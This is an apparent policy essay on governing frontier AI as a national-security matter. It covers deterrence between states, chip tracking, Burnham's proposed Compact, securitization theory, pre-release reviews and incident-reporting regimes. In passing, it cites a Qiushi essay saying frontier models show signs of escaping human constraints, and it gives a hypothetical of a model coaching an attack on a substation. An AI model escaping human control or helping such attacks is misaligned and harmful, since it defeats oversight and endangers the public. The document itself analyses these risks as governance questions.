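Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang reject a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they doubt that rivals would let it go ahead. They expect a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which each state holds back from building an AI that would let it dominate the others because it knows its rivals would sabotage the attempt. The rivals might begin by spying and secretly tampering with training runs, then launch cyberattacks on data centers, and finally bomb them.

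This kind of deterrence works only if rivals can recognize a dangerous project in time, have the means to stop it, and roughly agree on what counts as dangerous. Recognizing one is the main difficulty. Satellite images can reveal a large data center, but not whether its computers are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Even the NSA reportedly learned of AI companies' progress on breaking encryption from the companies themselves. A foreign government with less information might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

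Spying would help, but relying on it puts deterrence in conflict with Aschenbrenner's plan. If the United States secured its AI companies well enough to stop all theft, China would find it harder to tell whether those companies were about to build superintelligence, and might attack out of fear.

The nonproliferation part of the strategy aims to keep dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists and criminals. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to treat advanced AI chips somewhat like uranium, by licensing exports and tracking where the chips are. They also want strong protection for model weights and safeguards built into the models. This approach assumes that dangerous capabilities depend on scarce things that a government can count and guard. The assumption holds better for the largest training projects than for hacking, which attackers can do with open models.

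For competitiveness, they recommend making more chips in the United States, because most advanced chips come from Taiwan, which China could blockade or invade. They reason that a country with its own supplies is harder to coerce. But this raises the security dilemma again, because factories that protect the United States against a blockade could also supply a bid for superintelligence, and China cannot easily tell which purpose they serve.

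The best-supported proposals in the two works are to protect model weights and track chips. Both require skills that security agencies have, but neither requires those agencies to decide which models the public may use.

### Speaking for humanity

Deterrence is meant to protect individual nations, but in November 2026 a British prime minister and a Chinese Communist Party journal both described AI as a danger to people everywhere.

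UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee on November 30 that countries must agree that humans will always keep control of AI, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. Burnham wants to use Britain's G20 presidency to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

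The Chinese text is *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay in Qiushi, the party's theory journal. It warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

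One sign that such language changes what states do would be a government accepting a disadvantage it would otherwise have avoided, for example by delaying a model, letting foreign inspectors into a data center, or telling a rival about an embarrassing accident. By early December, neither text had visibly led a government to do this.

The Compact would need support from the United States and China because the G20 works by consensus. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed Burnham's call, but an endorsement requires very little of his company.

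The Compact is also milder than its language about human control implies. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish two ways of speaking for humanity. The one-sentence statement of 2023 presents extinction as a threat that requires urgent action. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, describe catastrophic risks but recommend research and careful regulation. Burnham's Compact resembles the second kind, so it should be easier to accept, and it avoids the unlimited emergency powers that Hobson and Corry fear. But a country could honor every part of it and still build superintelligence as fast as possible. An agreement to slow down would have to limit the scale of training and track chips, since neither Washington nor Beijing would trust the other to comply.

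An essay in Qiushi is even less of a commitment by the Chinese government. Party officials read the journal for guidance, so the essay could be meant to prepare them for stricter rules or for negotiations. But it could equally be a way to justify tighter control at home, or be meant mainly for foreign readers.

The clearest recent step between the US and Chinese governments, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, came before either text. The White House announced it around Xi Jinping's state visit in September, and Amodei (2026) praises the White House for setting it up in a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. President Trump was describing AI as a contest with China at the time, so a shared interest in avoiding accidents probably explains the hotline better than concern for humanity does.

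Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe a similar sequence with biological weapons, in which states gave up their programs for national security reasons and only later negotiated the convention. If AI follows that pattern, appeals to humanity will be most useful for extending limits that each government already has its own reasons to want, and are unlikely to create those reasons.

### Ordinary policy

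Another option is to keep AI out of emergency politics altogether. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 texts on AI from US government bodies, scientific organizations and the press, and sorted them by how they treat danger. Texts based on threat identify an enemy and justify exceptional measures, while texts based on risk describe conditions that could lead to harm and recommend precautions. In ordinary politics, people bargain over how much safety to have relative to other goods.

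They tagged passages by theme and compared how often each theme appeared:

| Share of all tagged passages | Biden's 2023 executive order | Report of the National Security Commission on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | 20.32% | 3.34% |
| Militarization | 1.60% | 10.67% |

One proposal is for policy to move from treating AI as a threat to treating it as a risk to be managed, and eventually as a matter of ordinary politics. Managing a risk does not require an enemy, so rival governments can do it together, and officials can adjust the rules as they learn more.

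The contrast in the table arises partly because a commission on national security will naturally write about the military. Biden's order also combined mild language with a security power, since its reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act. The article acknowledges another drawback, that risk management can make insecurity feel permanent. Officials can manage a risk indefinitely, whereas an emergency should end at some point.

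The European Union's AI Act, an ordinary law, goes a long way toward a system to register, monitor and control every AI above a certain capability. The two researchers underrate their own proposal when they think that such a system would probably require securitization first.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on society's defenses. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but think the speed at which people and organizations change will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume this will produce superintelligence. They recommend reforming institutions and call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

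Resilience reduces the damage an attack does. A hospital with tested backups and patched software can survive an attack that uses any model, whether American, Chinese or homemade. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that relying on nonproliferation makes a society brittle, because nothing protects it once a dangerous model gets out. The British cyber agency's assessment of the 2026 hacking supports their argument, since it judged that ordinary precautions would have stopped nearly all of it.

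The argument is weaker for dangers that spread faster than people can respond. Backups do not help against an engineered virus, and a vaccine takes months to make and distribute. Resilience also takes time to build, so there is reason to hold some models back for a while. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos gave defenders time to repair flaws first.

A civilian agency could run such a program. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a blueprint that an AI developer published on June 3, the day after Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The blueprint would make CAISI the government's main evaluator of frontier models, and it includes a resilience strategy for biodefense, cybersecurity and computing.

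### When an emergency is justified

Ordinary policy can be too slow, so a standard for when to use emergency measures instead is useful. Rita Floyd's theory of just securitization offers one, adapted from just war theory. The threat must be real and must endanger the survival of something that deserves protection. Emergency measures must do less harm than they prevent and have a better chance of success than milder ones. Officials must also intend to remove the threat they name, and must end the emergency measures once it has passed.

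Some of the cyber danger is real. Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted an attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry in late November. But a ministry can recover from an attack, and Floyd requires a threat to survival. A national blackout lasting weeks, or the collapse of the encryption that banks rely on, would come much closer to that standard. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen 2026) cites reporting that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. If these employees are right, the danger is greater than anything the public has seen, but outsiders cannot check their claim.

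According to Floyd, a nation deserves protection because people's basic needs depend on it. Humanity meets that standard even more easily, but a company's market share does not, and neither does a lead over China for its own sake.

Two of the measures from 2026 differ in how proportionate they were. The reported request to pause work on breaking encryption affected one narrow line of research with an obvious danger. The June 12 export order led Anthropic to cut off every user of two models over a flaw whose seriousness was disputed. If Axios' account is accurate, the request comes much closer to meeting Floyd's standard.

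Restricting a new American model achieves little if attackers can do the same damage with an open model. If no open model comes close, the restriction might give defenders several useful months, but the case for it weakens after that. This is a reason to put time limits on such restrictions, which the Defense Department's surviving designation of Anthropic lacks.

Floyd's conditions are hard to enforce because the officials who declare an emergency are usually the first to judge whether the conditions are met. These officials may be sincere but wrong, and when the evidence is classified, others can correct them only through a process designed for that purpose.

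### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle. Michelle De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, wants a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress to be able to find out:

1. What makes a model "covered"?
2. How long can a review last, and what happens when the time runs out?
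3. Who gets early access, and by what criteria?
4. What can a developer do about a decision it thinks is wrong?
5. What will the public learn, and when?

For the first question, De Mooy suggests public thresholds with secret tests. Export controls have worked this way for decades. The government published the levels of encryption strength and hardware performance at which the rules applied, so companies could tell whether their products were covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test tasks secret.

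Computing power is a convenient threshold because a company knows the figure before training begins. The EU's AI Act sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, and Biden's order set it at 10^26. But a developer could train a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, just below the American threshold, and then use a little more training to teach it to hack. Better algorithms also let later models do more with less computing. De Mooy would therefore use computing power only to screen for models that need a closer look, and would update the criteria as the technology changes.

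De Mooy wants each review to have a fixed maximum length, with release by default when the time runs out. A review would end in one of five ways: approval, approval with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, or a restriction under a law that officials must name. The developer would receive written reasons and a description of what it must do to lift a restriction, and it could appeal to a different government authority.

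The public would get prompt notice of any restriction, along with yearly figures on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended. Congress would receive unclassified summaries. If the reviewing agency failed to report, it would have to notify Congress or an inspector general (an agency's internal watchdog). Repeated failures would trigger an expiry date, after which the program would end unless lawmakers renewed it. This rule is clever because the agency would risk losing the program if it kept withholding reports.

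De Mooy would have officials invoke a specific legal power to override the default to release, but no American law clearly provides one. If the NSA found on the last day of a review that a model could shut down power grids, officials would probably turn to export controls again, with all the problems of the June order. This kind of deadline works well only if Congress also creates a proper power to block a release.

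De Mooy adds that reviewing models one at a time misses dangers that arise when many AI agents work together. The July attack on Hugging Face suggests this omission is serious.

### Outside assessors, incident reports and a power to block

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a smaller change. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the standards for testing models. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on AI companies for money, and they already have secure buildings and staff with security clearances. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST, the civilian standards agency, would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and CISA.

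These centers might well catch a mistake in a classified benchmark. But the agencies they would be checking are among their main customers, so the centers are more independent of the companies than of the government.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) focuses on what happens after a model is released. Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, which tests AI models, proposes that a developer first write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that its model poses no unacceptable danger. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot help someone without hacking experience attack the power grid. If the developer later finds the model coaching such a person in an attack on a substation, it has an incident to report, even if the attack fails.

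The developer would have 24 hours to report it. A government agency could coordinate the emergency response, investigate the cause with access to the model, and order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. Both the deadline and the power to order fixes go beyond the reporting rules in New York and California.

Ortega models this system on the regulation of nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, all of which civilian agencies oversee. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, for instance, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant. A danger to national security can therefore justify strict rules without putting a security agency in charge.

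Ortega acknowledges two weaknesses in the plan. A developer could reduce its duty to report by claiming as little as possible, so someone would have to check that each case is complete. The plan also covers only models that the public can use, though it could be extended. As written, it would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were still in internal testing at OpenAI.

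Amodei's November plan would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next. It would also require risk assessments, testing, audits, and outside evaluators who work at a company with much the same access as its employees. The government could block training or releases. Amodei had asked for part of this in June, when he wrote that officials should be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The export order against his company came two days after that report, without the safety standards he had in mind.

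The proposals differ in which harms of securitization they would reduce:

| Design | Shift of authority to security agencies | Loss of public deliberation | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Mooy's five questions | Limits the NSA's discretion but leaves it in charge | Addresses this most directly | No direct effect |
| Federation of American Scientists | Adds a check on the NSA and gives NIST a task | Publishes the criteria for partners; tests stay secret | No direct effect |
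| Ortega's incident reports | Depends on the agency; the precedents are civilian | Small effect, since reports go to the government | Some, if shared fixes stop companies from gaining by carelessness |
| Amodei's statutory powers | Depends on which agency Congress chooses | Would move the debate over the rules into Congress | Slows US companies, but not China |

Only Amodei's plan tries to slow development directly. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, objects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is much too short for that. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate a deal with China. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Both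 positions depend on what China would do, which US law cannot control.

### Sacks's objection

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are meant to restrain. He argued that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", but that businesses building small custom models cannot. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants much more regulation than Sacks does but also warns against letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

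The objection is strong against a law that applies to every developer. A $5 million audit is a minor expense for a company that spends $10 billion a year, but it could bankrupt a startup. Lawmakers can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, as New York does. But VandeHei and Allen note that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards.

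Regulatory capture does not explain the proposed waiting period well, because the company with the strongest model would lose the most by not using it for research, and its competitors would have time to catch up. Sacks's objection also applies to the system his administration has built, because the unpublished framework gives an advantage to the companies that have read it, even without a law. Publishing the rules, as De Mooy recommends, would remove that advantage at almost no cost to startups.

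Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and that their leaders have called for a bill on AI's dangers. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses. In the meantime, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the minimum wait Amodei wants the law to require.
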